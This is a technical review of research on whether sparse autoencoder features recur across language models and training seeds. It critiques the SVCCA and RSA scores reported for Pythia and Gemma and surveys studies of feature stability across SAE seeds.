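They ran two significance tests on each group. Test 1 keeps the group's latents and shuffles their partners 1,000 times to check whether the pairing matters within the topic. Every Pythia group in the table passed on both measures. The Countries group in Gemma did not pass, with a p-value of 0.07. This is weak evidence that the two Gemma models arrange countries differently, because with only 21 pairs, random pairings average 0.17 and a real but moderate match is hard to detect.

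Test 1 shuffles only within a topic, so passing it shows that the scores reflect more than a rough division of the dictionaries into topics. However, a group can contain several latents for the same word. In the Emotions group, four of the 24 Pythia-70m latents respond to "free" and four to "pain", and the counts in Pythia-160m are five and four. If latents for the same word have similar directions, pairing each "free" latent in one model with any "free" latent in the other would already score well. Lan and colleagues report that only a few words recur in the layers they checked, but they did not analyse this thoroughly. The keyword lists also define concepts loosely, since "free" and "kind" often have nothing to do with emotion.

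Test 2 compares each semantic group with same-sized sets of randomly chosen latents. Every group passed at every layer, and Lan and colleagues conclude that semantic groups are more similar across models than other parts of the dictionaries. But the random sets do not consist of well-correlated pairs, so a semantic group could score higher simply because its latents correlate well with their counterparts in the other model. A fairer test, which Lan and colleagues propose as future work, would compare the group with equally many correlated pairs from anywhere in the dictionaries.

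The two measures rank the Pythia groups differently. Countries has the second-highest SVCCA score in the table but one of the lowest RSA scores, with a p-value of 0.03. The names of the months, a group not in the table, have the highest RSA score for these layers, 0.76. Lan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found month features arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, which is an independent reason to expect this arrangement to recur. Part of the agreement may again come from repeated words, because the group has 32 pairs for only 12 months.

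### Limits that the study acknowledges

Lan and colleagues tried pairing latents only by what they seem to mean, which would remove the need for a shared tokenizer. This worked well in some cases but not consistently, perhaps because the pairs were worse. They compared only a sample of the available SAEs, mostly with the same or similar numbers of latents, and used small token samples because their computing resources were limited.

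They write that many parts of the feature spaces outside the selected subsets are dissimilar, and that this could mean either that the models lack common features there or that the SAEs failed to find them. They don't claim convergence, and four pairs of fully trained models from three families could not support that claim.

### A second study of Gemma 2

*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, aiming to extend it to models of clearly different sizes. It describes the earlier study as covering only models of similar size, but the 2025 revision of that study includes the same two Gemma models, so the main experiments overlap. Both teams used pretrained SAEs, probably the same ones.

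The results agree closely. Son and colleagues found the highest SVCCA score, 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, with scores of 0.64 to 0.71 in neighbouring middle layers. Early layers scored about 0.35, and layer 39 of the larger model averaged 0.37. RSA followed the same pattern but reached only 0.22. Random pairings averaged between 0.005 and 0.034 on SVCCA. The agreement shows that another team can reproduce the scores, but it adds little evidence about other models. Son and colleagues also call universality a structural property of the Gemma family, not an accident of size or training noise, but they cannot rule out such accidents because they tested only one model of each size, with no repeated training runs.

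Son and colleagues repeatedly take the most strongly correlated pair among the latents that are still unmatched, instead of dropping latents that share a partner. This greedy method gives a one-to-one matching, although not necessarily the best one overall. When they let several latents share a partner, the highest SVCCA score fell only from 0.73 to 0.69, and the highest RSA score from 0.22 to about 0.20. For these models, the scores do not depend much on how the method handles duplicates.

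Son and colleagues also repeated the layer comparison with cosine similarity and Euclidean distance instead of Pearson correlation, and found no significant change. They do not make clear whether they replaced the distances inside RSA or the correlations used to pair features. If they replaced the RSA distances, the result eases the worry that Lan and colleagues may have used a distance that is not rotation-invariant.

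Their other addition concerns combined concept groups. Using keywords from GPT-4o and WordNet, a database of word meanings, they merged pairs of groups and scored each union as one set:

| Merged groups | Layers (2B and 9B) | SVCCA | Shuffled partners | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and Time | 10 and 10 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Nature and People | 10 and 10 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.0 |
| Country and People | 10 and 19 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

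The data are too limited to support Son and colleagues' suggestion that the models represent the union of countries and people differently because they rarely group the two together during training. The low score comes from a different pair of layers and is below the average for shuffled partners. If the p-value is the share of shuffled pairings that score at least as high, a below-average score should give a large p-value, not 0.02. The low score more likely reflects bad pairs or an unstable calculation, as in the Pythia case where SVCCA jumped from 0.03 to 0.35 after a change in the filtering.

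They also joined words into phrases such as "happy child", but had the resources to test only one combination, emotions with time. Layer 6 of the smaller model scored 0.27 against layer 2 of the larger one and 0.53 against layer 10, while shuffled partners averaged 0.02. They argue from this that early layers represent phrases more strongly than single words. One combination tested in two pairs of layers is weak evidence for such a general claim. The low shuffled average also suggests that the phrase set contains many more pairs than the single-word groups, so the phrase and single-word scores are not directly comparable.

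Son and colleagues hope that researchers can build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. Any tool that relies on directions would have to be adapted, because a steering vector with 2,304 coordinates can't be added to a residual stream with 3,584. Even between models of equal width, the vector would first need the right rotation. Neither study estimates a map for converting directions from one model to another.

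### Matching single features without coordinates

Some older studies only match latents by their activations, which tests whether two models share features but not whether a rotation maps one model's feature directions onto the other's.

Bricken and colleagues introduced this kind of matching for SAEs. They trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in random seed, and fitted a dictionary of 4,096 latents to each model's 512 neurons. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. They suggest that some latents may match poorly because the models really differ, or because the two dictionaries split the same broad feature into different parts. They also describe similarity between models with the same architecture and training data as the most minimal version of universality one could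 hope for.

A second comparison was based on the latents' effects on the output. A latent's logit weights describe how much its activity raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token. Like activations, they can be compared directly across models because the vocabulary is the same. The two comparisons often gave different results. A pair of latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two latents fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicted the full stop that follows it. Their activation correlation was 0.98, but their logit-weight correlation was negative.

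Bricken and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to interference. In the "pone" example, only the full stop has a high logit weight in both models. The weights for the other tokens look like noise and may be harmless, because other parts of the model already make those tokens unlikely. To test this, they multiplied each latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next. These products agreed well across the models whenever the activations did, so the matched latents helped to predict the same tokens.

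The clear disagreement in logit weights also counts against an exact rotation between these two small models. Apart from normalisation, a logit weight is the inner product of the direction a latent writes to the residual stream and a token's output vector. If one rotation took all these directions and output vectors from one model to the other, every inner product would stay the same and the logit weights would agree exactly. The disagreement is weaker evidence against an approximate rotation, because the correlation counts thousands of irrelevant tokens as much as the few that the latent helps to predict.

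*Towards Universality* extends activation matching to models with different architectures. Pythia-160m has 12 layers and Mamba-130m has 24, but both have a 768-dimensional residual stream and were trained on the same text dataset. The study uses an SAE with 24,576 latents for each layer. For every Pythia latent, it searches all 24 Mamba layers, almost 590,000 latents, for the best match. For comparison, it repeats the search with a Pythia model trained from a different seed, and with new SAEs trained on the original Pythia model. The table gives the average best correlation, along with results for models with 2.8 billion parameters.

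| Pythia latents matched with | Small models | 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| Another Pythia model | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

Searching so many candidates will produce some high correlations by chance. To estimate this effect, the study also matched Pythia with random SAEs of the same size and sparsity, and the average correlation stayed below 0.2. Neurons had an average best correlation of only 0.291 between the two architectures.

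In the small models, changing the architecture lowers the average best correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the model seed does. Retraining the SAE on the same model lowers it by 0.194 from a perfect match. Much of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the models. The results for individual latents are consistent with this. For more than 60% of the Pythia latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best in the other Pythia model.

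The averages were similar with other text collections, other penalty strengths and TopK SAEs. Matching in the opposite direction, from Mamba to Pythia, gave a higher average of 0.74. *Towards Universality* attributes this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which are easier to match.

To test whether simple features match better, the study used GPT-4o to rate the complexity of latents from the examples that activated them most strongly. The simplest latents, such as those for a single word, prefix or punctuation mark, had correlations close to 1. More complex latents mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8. A pair for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83, and a pair for the idea of being or a state of being had one of 0.295. Two latents can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples, which lowers their correlation. Below about 0.2, most latents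 had no clear interpretation. A low correlation could mean that a feature is missing from the other model, that it is complex, or that the latent was never meaningful. The study could not distinguish between these explanations and did not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

### Agreement in activations and agreement in directions

Activation matching and the geometric scores give similar results for depth. A latent halfway up Pythia usually has its best match about halfway up Mamba, although Mamba has twice as many layers. In Lan and colleagues' geometric comparisons, one model's middle layers are also most similar to the other's middle layers.

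The layers whose features pair up best are not always the ones with the highest SVCCA and RSA scores. Son and colleagues found the highest average activation correlations near the two ends of the Gemma models, for example between layer 2 of both models and between layer 22 of the smaller and layer 39 of the larger, but the SVCCA scores there were relatively low. In Pythia, more pairs survived the filters between layer 1 of each model than between any other two layers, but other combinations had the highest SVCCA and RSA scores. Lan and colleagues note that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

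The complexity results may explain the early-layer results. *Towards Universality* found that correlations fall with depth in Pythia, as features become more complex. Early latents often respond to single tokens, and two latents for the same token correlate almost perfectly as long as both models can identify it, even if the models arrange the tokens differently. Middle layers contain more complex features, which correlate less well individually but may relate to one another more consistently across models. No one has tested this explanation directly, and it does not cover the late layers, where features should be complex but Son and colleagues still found high correlations.

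## What the high SVCCA and low RSA scores show

The clearest cross-model result is between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, which have an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195. Lan and colleagues treat both scores as evidence that the feature spaces are similar up to a rotation. If one space were an exact rotation of the other, both scores would be 1. Random pairings had an average RSA score of 0.0004, so the two spaces are clearly related in some way. But the rank order of distances between features in one model explains only about 4% of the variance in the rank order in the other.

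The low RSA scores don't seem to come from a software error. When Lan and colleagues compared an SAE with itself, RSA came to 99–100%. This shows that the procedure can return a perfect score, though it doesn't test invariance to rotation because the coordinates stay the same. Using Pearson distance by mistake would probably make little difference in streams this wide. The shortfall therefore probably comes from the directions or from the pairing.

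### Crowded distances

One could defend the rotation claim by arguing that RSA is too sensitive to small changes in distance to confirm it. Two random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions have an inner product of about zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.021, so 95% of the distances between such vectors lie between about 1.385 and 1.443. Changing a typical distance by 1% would move it past a third of the others in RSA's ranking of distances.

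However, the effect of noise on the distances also shrinks as the dimension grows. Suppose that, after the best rotation, each direction $y_i$ in the second model is a mixture of its partner $x_i$ and a random direction $e_i$:

$$y_i = c\,x_i + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,e_i$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between each rotated direction and its partner. If the $x_i$ and $e_i$ are spread evenly over all directions, the inner products in the two models have a correlation of $c^2$, however many dimensions there are. A cosine of 0.95 then gives an RSA score of about 0.90, so crowding alone doesn't make RSA fragile. An RSA score of 0.195 would imply a cosine of about 0.45, or an angle of more than 60 degrees.

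The result is very different if the noise lies in a few dimensions. Random directions confined to ten dimensions have inner products with a standard deviation of 0.32, about 15 times as large as in the full stream. A modest amount of such noise can outweigh the small inner products that the two models share. If $a = 1 - c^2$ is the noise's share of each direction's squared length, and the noise occupies $k$ of the $d$ dimensions, the correlation is approximately

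$$\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-a^2+a^2 d/k}}$$

The table uses $d = 2{,}304$ and compares noise in all dimensions with noise in only ten.

| Cosine between partners | Angle | RSA, noise in all dimensions | RSA, noise in ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.87 | 30° | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 63° | 0.20 | 0.02 |

An RSA score of 0.2 is therefore compatible with both a fairly good rotational fit (30 degrees) and a poor one (63 degrees). Distinguishing them would require fitting the rotation and measuring the angles.

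Incorrect pairs also lower the RSA score. Suppose a rotation relates the correct pairs exactly, but only a fraction $q$ of all pairs are correct and the rest are random. The distance between two features then matches across the models only when both features are paired correctly, so the RSA score is about $q^2$. A score of 0.195 would correspond to about 44% of the pairs being correct.

### Gemma and its fine-tuned version

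Comparing two models that already share coordinates gives some idea of how much RSA scores drop in practice, even when no rotation is needed. Lan and colleagues compared layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with the same layer of its instruction-tuned version, which inherits the base model's coordinates because fine-tuning starts from its weights. The SVCCA score was 0.84, but the RSA score was only 0.25.

If two versions of one model have an RSA score of 0.25, a score of 0.195 between two different Gemma models does not show that they differ much more in geometry than the two versions do. This weakens the case against a rotation between separately trained models. The low scores could come largely from the SAEs, which may learn different directions for the same feature, or from errors in pairing the features.

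The tuned model doesn't give a true upper limit, though, because fine-tuning may have moved some features. Measuring the cosine between paired features without alignment would help separate these explanations. High cosines would mean that RSA is missing agreement that exists, while low ones would suggest that the low scores come from the SAEs, the pairs, or the fine-tuning.

### How many directions SVCCA compared

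The high SVCCA scores seem to support the rotation claim better, but what they show depends on how many directions the truncation kept. Lan and colleagues describe the score as the mean of the top canonical correlations but don't say how many. Their averages for randomly shuffled partners make it possible to estimate the number.

The chance level for $n$ pairs is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ with one direction per side, as shown earlier, and rises to about $1.15/\sqrt{n}$ with two. The table compares both formulas with the averages for the Pythia concept groups.

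| Group | Pairs | Reported average | One direction | Two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The six Gemma groups also fit the one-direction formula to within 0.02. A few of the differences are larger than expected from 1,000 shuffles, so the formula is not exact, but a two-direction formula would fit much worse. The numbers also rule out a calculation that keeps many directions and reports only the highest canonical correlation, because its chance level would be even higher.

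The results are similar for larger sets of features. In the main Gemma 2 comparison, fewer than 5,000 pairs should give a chance level of at least 0.011. Ten random pairings averaged 0.009, which is within the expected scatter. In a small model trained on children's stories, the average was 0.004, somewhat below the predicted 0.007 to 0.008, but additional directions would raise the prediction and widen the gap.

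The most likely explanation is that SVCCA kept a single direction from each dictionary. This inference rests on the published averages and assumes that the CCA step searched all the combinations available to it. Checking the code that Lan and colleagues released would settle the question.

### What a single shared direction implies

If the inference is right, SVCCA reduces each feature to one number, its position along the direction in which its dictionary varies most, and correlates these numbers across paired features. A score of 0.70 would then mean that the features' positions in one Gemma model predict about half of the variance in their partners' positions in the other.

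Such a score gives no information about the other 2,303 dimensions of the smaller stream. It is equally compatible with any rotation that maps one leading direction to the other, whatever that rotation does to the rest of the space. The score also does not show that even a general linear map would fit the remaining directions.

A single shared direction could even account for the RSA score. Let $v$ be the share of a dictionary's variance along its leading direction, and let $r$ be the correlation between partners' positions. If nothing else in the two dictionaries agrees, and both have $d$ dimensions, the correlation between their inner products is roughly

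$$\frac{r^2v^2}{v^2+(1-v)^2/d}$$

With $r = 0.70$, $d = 2{,}304$ and 2% of the variance along the leading direction, this comes to 0.24. Spearman correlation would be somewhat lower, around 0.2, because a few extreme inner products produce much of the agreement. One shared direction with 2% of the variance would therefore give scores close to the published 0.70 for SVCCA and 0.195 for RSA.

This is only a possibility, because it depends on how much of the variance lies along the leading direction. It is also unclear what that direction represents, though it could separate features of common words from features of rare ones, or features that respond to a single token from those that respond to a theme. Removing the leading direction from both dictionaries and computing RSA again would test whether any agreement remains.

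The two scores also make it unlikely that a rotation relates all the correct pairs exactly. If one did, and the wrong pairs were random, the SVCCA score with one direction per side would equal the fraction of correct pairs, so 0.70 would mean that 70% are correct. RSA would then be about $0.7^2$, or 0.49, well above the measured 0.195. The rotation could still be exact only if the wrong pairs agreed along the leading direction but not in most of their distances. This could happen if the pairing often chose a related feature instead of the right one.

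### Concept groups with high RSA scores

The similarity is harder to dismiss for some concept groups. For example, the names of the months reached an RSA score of 0.76 between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, although, as noted earlier, repeated words may have produced part of this agreement.

We can estimate how much latents for the same word contribute to the RSA score. Let $p$ be the fraction of distances that connect two latents for the same word. If these distances are the shortest in both models and the other distances are unrelated across the models, the Spearman score is $3p(1-p)$. With 32 latents spread evenly over 12 months, $p$ is about 0.06 and the score is only 0.16. An uneven spread could raise the score to at most 0.75, and only if half of all distances connected latents for the same month. The two models must therefore also agree to some extent on which months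 lie close together.

The Emotions group had an RSA score of 0.46. Repeated words could account for about 0.2 of that, judging by the word counts that Lan and colleagues list. The Countries score of 0.10 is much weaker evidence, since the group has 32 latents for at most 19 countries, and this repetition could produce most or all of the score. The high SVCCA score for Countries, 0.72, may therefore reflect little more than one shared contrast among the features.

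The RSA evidence for a shared arrangement is strongest for months and emotions, which together make up 56 pairs, while the full comparison between these layers has 4,796. A rotation that fits the months may not fit other features, and each concept group could need its own.

### The jump from 0.03 to 0.35

A one-direction score can also change abruptly. This may explain why the SVCCA score between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m jumped from 0.03 to 0.35 when the rule against shared partners reduced the number of pairs from 7,788 to 3,152.

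The low score is a sign that SVCCA kept few directions. Plain CCA on 7,788 random pairs in these streams would give a typical correlation of about 0.31, so an average over all directions could hardly fall to 0.03, but a score based on one direction per side easily could. Suppose both models have two prominent directions, $A$ and $B$, with almost equal variance. If $A$ comes first in one model and $B$ in the other, the score is close to zero even though the models share both. Dropping some features can change the order in one model and bring the score close to 1.

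Shared partners could cause such a switch. If hundreds of latents in the smaller model have the same partner, that partner's direction is repeated in hundreds of rows of the other matrix. The leading direction may then mainly separate these rows from the rest and have no equivalent in the smaller model. A larger sample of 90,000 tokens, again with shared partners, also produced an outlier at layer 3, so a shortage of tokens is probably not the whole cause. Lan and colleagues suggest that matching errors may be responsible, which is compatible with this explanation.

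The number of pairs removed can't explain the jump by itself. Between layer 5 of Pythia-70m and layer 1 of Pythia-160m, the same rule removed 84% of the pairs, from 19,549 down to 3,115, without a comparable jump.

The same instability might explain why countries and people combined scored 0.03 in Son and colleagues' results, against 0.13 for shuffled partners. With one direction per side and a chance level of 0.13, about one random pairing in seven would score below 0.03.

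### Random pairing as a baseline

Almost all of the SVCCA and RSA scores for whole layers are far above those of random pairings, but agreement on broad topics would be enough to produce these higher scores. The real pairs join latents that fire on the same tokens, while a random pair might join a latent for January to one for a programming term.

Large samples also make very weak relations significant. With 4,796 pairs and one direction per side, a correlation of 0.03 already has a p-value below 0.05. Under Lan and colleagues' definition, all the paired features would then count as "analogous". A low p-value is evidence that some relation exists, but it doesn't measure how closely the arrangements agree.

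Lan and colleagues argue that consistently high scores require correctly paired features. Their results when features could share partners suggest that the pairing need not be very exact. Forbidding shared partners removed 3,374 of 8,170 pairs between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, but across the layers it changed most scores only slightly. If each latent has at most one true counterpart, many of the removed pairs must have been wrong. Alternatively, the removed pairs may have matched several specialised latents to one broader latent, in which case the high scores reflect agreement between neighbourhoods of features rather than between individual features.

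### Filters and a randomised model

Lan and colleagues chose their filters partly by how the filters affected the real scores. The random pairings played no part in that choice, so comparing against them also doesn't correct for it.

The researchers checked whether filtering out latents for random tokens would also raise the SVCCA score. They paired the latents of two SAEs with different seeds on a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Filtering out latents for full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94. In ten further runs, they filtered out latents for seven randomly chosen tokens instead, and the score stayed at 0.73.

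The check shows that full stops and padding have a specific effect, but these tokens are so common that they probably involve many more latents than seven random tokens do. The random filters may therefore have removed too few latents to affect the score. Removing equal numbers of latents would be a fairer comparison. If SVCCA uses one direction, a large cluster of punctuation latents could also determine that direction in one SAE but not in the other. Removing the cluster would then raise the score without making the remaining features any more alike.

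A control with a randomised model addresses the concern about pairing more directly. Lan and colleagues randomised all the weights in a copy of Pythia-70m except those in the embedding layer. They trained SAEs on the copy and on the original, using 100 million tokens each, and compared the SAEs with the usual method. The SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, even between corresponding layers.

This is good evidence that the method doesn't create high scores by itself. The remaining pairs had correlated activations and had passed the same filters, but their directions did not match. The copy also kept the original token embeddings, which remain part of the residual stream at every layer. If pairing latents by token were enough to produce a high score, this comparison probably should have produced one. Lan and colleagues conclude that their method detects structure in the model's computation,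 not just sparsity in the text.

Two problems weaken the control. On average, only about 1% of pairs (roughly 330 of 32,768) passed the filters, so the comparison covers a small and perhaps unusual set. SAEs trained on so few tokens also sometimes show almost no similarity even when both come from the intact model, so poor SAE quality may account for part of the low score. Nor can the control show whether the original scores reflect detailed feature geometry or broad topics, because a randomised model has learned neither.

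### Stronger baselines

Lan and colleagues also propose comparing concept groups with groups of unrelated keywords. They would check by hand that each word belongs to a different category. Both this baseline and the earlier one, which uses equally many correlated pairs, would consist of matched features that don't share a topic. If a concept group scored higher, that would show that its features are arranged more similarly across models than matched features in general.

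They write that high p-values in these tests would support their view. Under the definition they use elsewhere, it would take low p-values.

These tests concern differences between concept groups, so they would not show whether a whole dictionary matches up to a rotation. A stricter baseline could replace each latent's partner with a close competitor, such as the latent with the fifth-highest activation correlation. The substitutes would usually respond to similar text, preserving topics and common tokens but breaking the exact matches. If the scores barely fell, the original scores would show only that related features occupy related regions. SVCCA would also need to keep ten or a hundred directions, with a separate chance level for each number, because a one-direction score could stay high even with the wrong partners.

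## Different SAEs on the same model: comparisons without a rotation

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model share an activation space, so their decoder directions are already in the same coordinates. Comparing them requires no rotation, and the cosine between two decoder directions can replace SVCCA and RSA. Because the model is the same, if a latent in one dictionary has no counterpart in the other, the difference must come from the SAEs' starting weights, training data or architecture.

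When two models' features seem to disagree, the disagreement could come from the models or the SAEs. Comparing different SAEs on the same model shows how much the SAEs produce alone. Two models whose features matched exactly up to a rotation would normally show about the same amount of disagreement.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents recurred with a second seed. They computed the best one-to-one assignment between latents twice, once from the encoder weights and once from the decoder directions. Under their strict rule, a latent counts as shared only if both assignments give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

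Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should treat agreement between training runs as a main goal when they evaluate SAEs. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents of TopK SAEs on language model activations, and conclude that SAEs can be highly consistent with the right architecture.

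The two numbers are more compatible than they seem, because one is the share of latents above a threshold and the other is an average cosine. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of number for similar SAEs in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m from three seeds, each with 8,192 latents, 64 of them active on each token. The average cosine between a latent and its best match in another seed was 0.79, and 64% of latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both other seeds.

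The number of seeds also matters. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE had a match in about 75% of the others, but only 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the others.

Requiring the encoders to agree as well lowers the share much further. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the strict rule to BatchTopK SAEs trained on different amounts of text from Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. Between an SAE trained on 50 million tokens and one trained on 500 million, 83% of latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder assignments, but only 29% also had both cosines above 0.7. The two SAEs probably started from the same weights,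 because in two of the three example pairs from a companion experiment, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with different initialisations. With different seeds, the share could be lower still.

With only 5 million training tokens, the assignments agreed for 67% of latents and 2% passed the strict rule. Yet this SAE's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token SAE's did. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that individual latents would recur in another SAE.

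### Architecture, sparsity and width

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on layer 7 of GPT-2, using SAEs with 16,384 latents each. In the table, "stable" latents have a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and "unstable" latents have a match in at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

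| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, reconstruct as well as the TopK SAE with 80 active latents and are clearly more stable. The ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct worst. Among the TopK SAEs, those that allow more active latents reconstruct better but agree less across seeds. Lim and colleagues found a much steeper decline on Pythia-70m, where the share of stable latents fell from 64% with 64 active latents to 3% with 256. With 256, more than two thirds of the latents never fired, but even among the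 rest only about 16% were stable.

A wider dictionary can lower or raise the stable share. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Pythia-160M, the stable share fell from 51% to 32% at layer 7 but rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4. The large dictionary that Paulo and Belrose used may therefore have contributed to their low figure, but width alone can't explain it.

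Longer training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, the share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

### SVCCA between two seeds

Lan and colleagues also ran seed comparisons and scored them with SVCCA. On Pythia-70m, SAEs at the same layer averaged 0.376. On the one-layer TinyStories model, the score reached 0.94 after filtering.

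The Pythia average, from SAEs trained on a single model, is well below the 0.70 that the same researchers found between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. One likely reason is short training. Lan and colleagues trained other Pythia-70m SAEs on only 100 million tokens, and if the seed runs were similar, many latents had not yet settled. Lim and colleagues found that, of the latents they could label as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

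SVCCA may also understate the agreement. If it compares only the leading direction of each dictionary, as seems likely, two SAEs could share most of their latents and still score poorly. Comparing matched latents by cosine similarity would avoid this problem.

### What stable and unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues score each latent separately. They take one SAE as the anchor and search each of the other 95 dictionaries for the direction closest to a given decoder direction $d_i$. The stability score is the share of dictionaries in which that direction is close enough:

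$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\, d_i \cdot d_j^{(s)} \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $d_j^{(s)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in the $s$-th other SAE. Chance has almost no effect on the score, because among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.14. But 0.7 is still a loose standard. Two directions with that cosine are 46 degrees apart, so a match means that they are clearly related but not necessarily the same.

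A large group of latents is stable, recurring in nearly every SAE, a smaller group is unstable, recurring in almost none, and relatively few fall in between. To compare the two groups, Gerasimov and colleagues set selected latents to zero and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers zeroed four unstable latents for every stable one. The unstable set then fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable set, but zeroing it still did far less damage on both measures.

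Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues used a language model to describe what activates each latent. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tro", while a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

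Latents for punctuation and formatting are also common in the unstable group. Another possible explanation for the higher scores Lan and colleagues obtained after filtering out punctuation is that the filter removed latents that would not have recurred even in a second SAE on the same model.

Lan and colleagues also found low scores between Pythia-70m and its randomised copy. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear that the method detects learned structure, because of a control with a randomly initialised GPT-2. In that control, the share of stable latents collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. If SAEs on a random network don't even match one another, they would also score poorly against an SAE on any other network.

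Unstable latents can still be useful. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the most stable ones. After brief training, it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its latents moved towards less stable directions during training, so those directions must help with reconstruction.

### Unstable latents in shared subspaces

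An unstable latent may be missing from the other dictionaries because they do not cover its part of the activation space, or because they cover it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues find evidence for the second explanation.

They first measured how many dimensions each group of latents occupies. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of a matrix of decoder directions and $q_k = \sigma_k/\sum_j\sigma_j$, the effective rank is

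$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big)$$

The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if the directions spread evenly over all of them, and is smaller if they favour some. For equally large groups, it was about 81% of the stream's dimensions for stable latents and 65% for unstable ones.

They then tested whether these subspaces recur across seeds. The leading singular directions of one SAE's unstable latents captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable latents as that second SAE's own leading directions did. A classifier that predicted from a decoder direction whether a latent was unstable also worked almost as well on a different seed. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, levelled off at about 0.7, while labelling every latent unstable would give less than 0.25.

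"Lower-rank" is relative here, since 65% of 768 dimensions is still about 500. Two subspaces that large must overlap in at least 232 dimensions, even if they are unrelated. Language model activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, which pushes every SAE toward the same directions during training. A useful control would test whether the leading directions of the activations capture the unstable latents equally well.

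Two SAEs can represent the same subspace with different latents. Suppose the model represents the days of the week as a circle in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. In both, non-negative combinations of at most two latents can reach every point in the plane, so both can reconstruct the days exactly. But each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other SAE, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7.

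The two sets of latents differ by a rotation of 60 degrees. This rotation moves only the latents and leaves the activations in place, so each latent responds to a different range of days. The ambiguity is therefore in the choice of basis inside the dictionary. A rotation that could relate two models would instead rotate the residual stream, which moves the activations.

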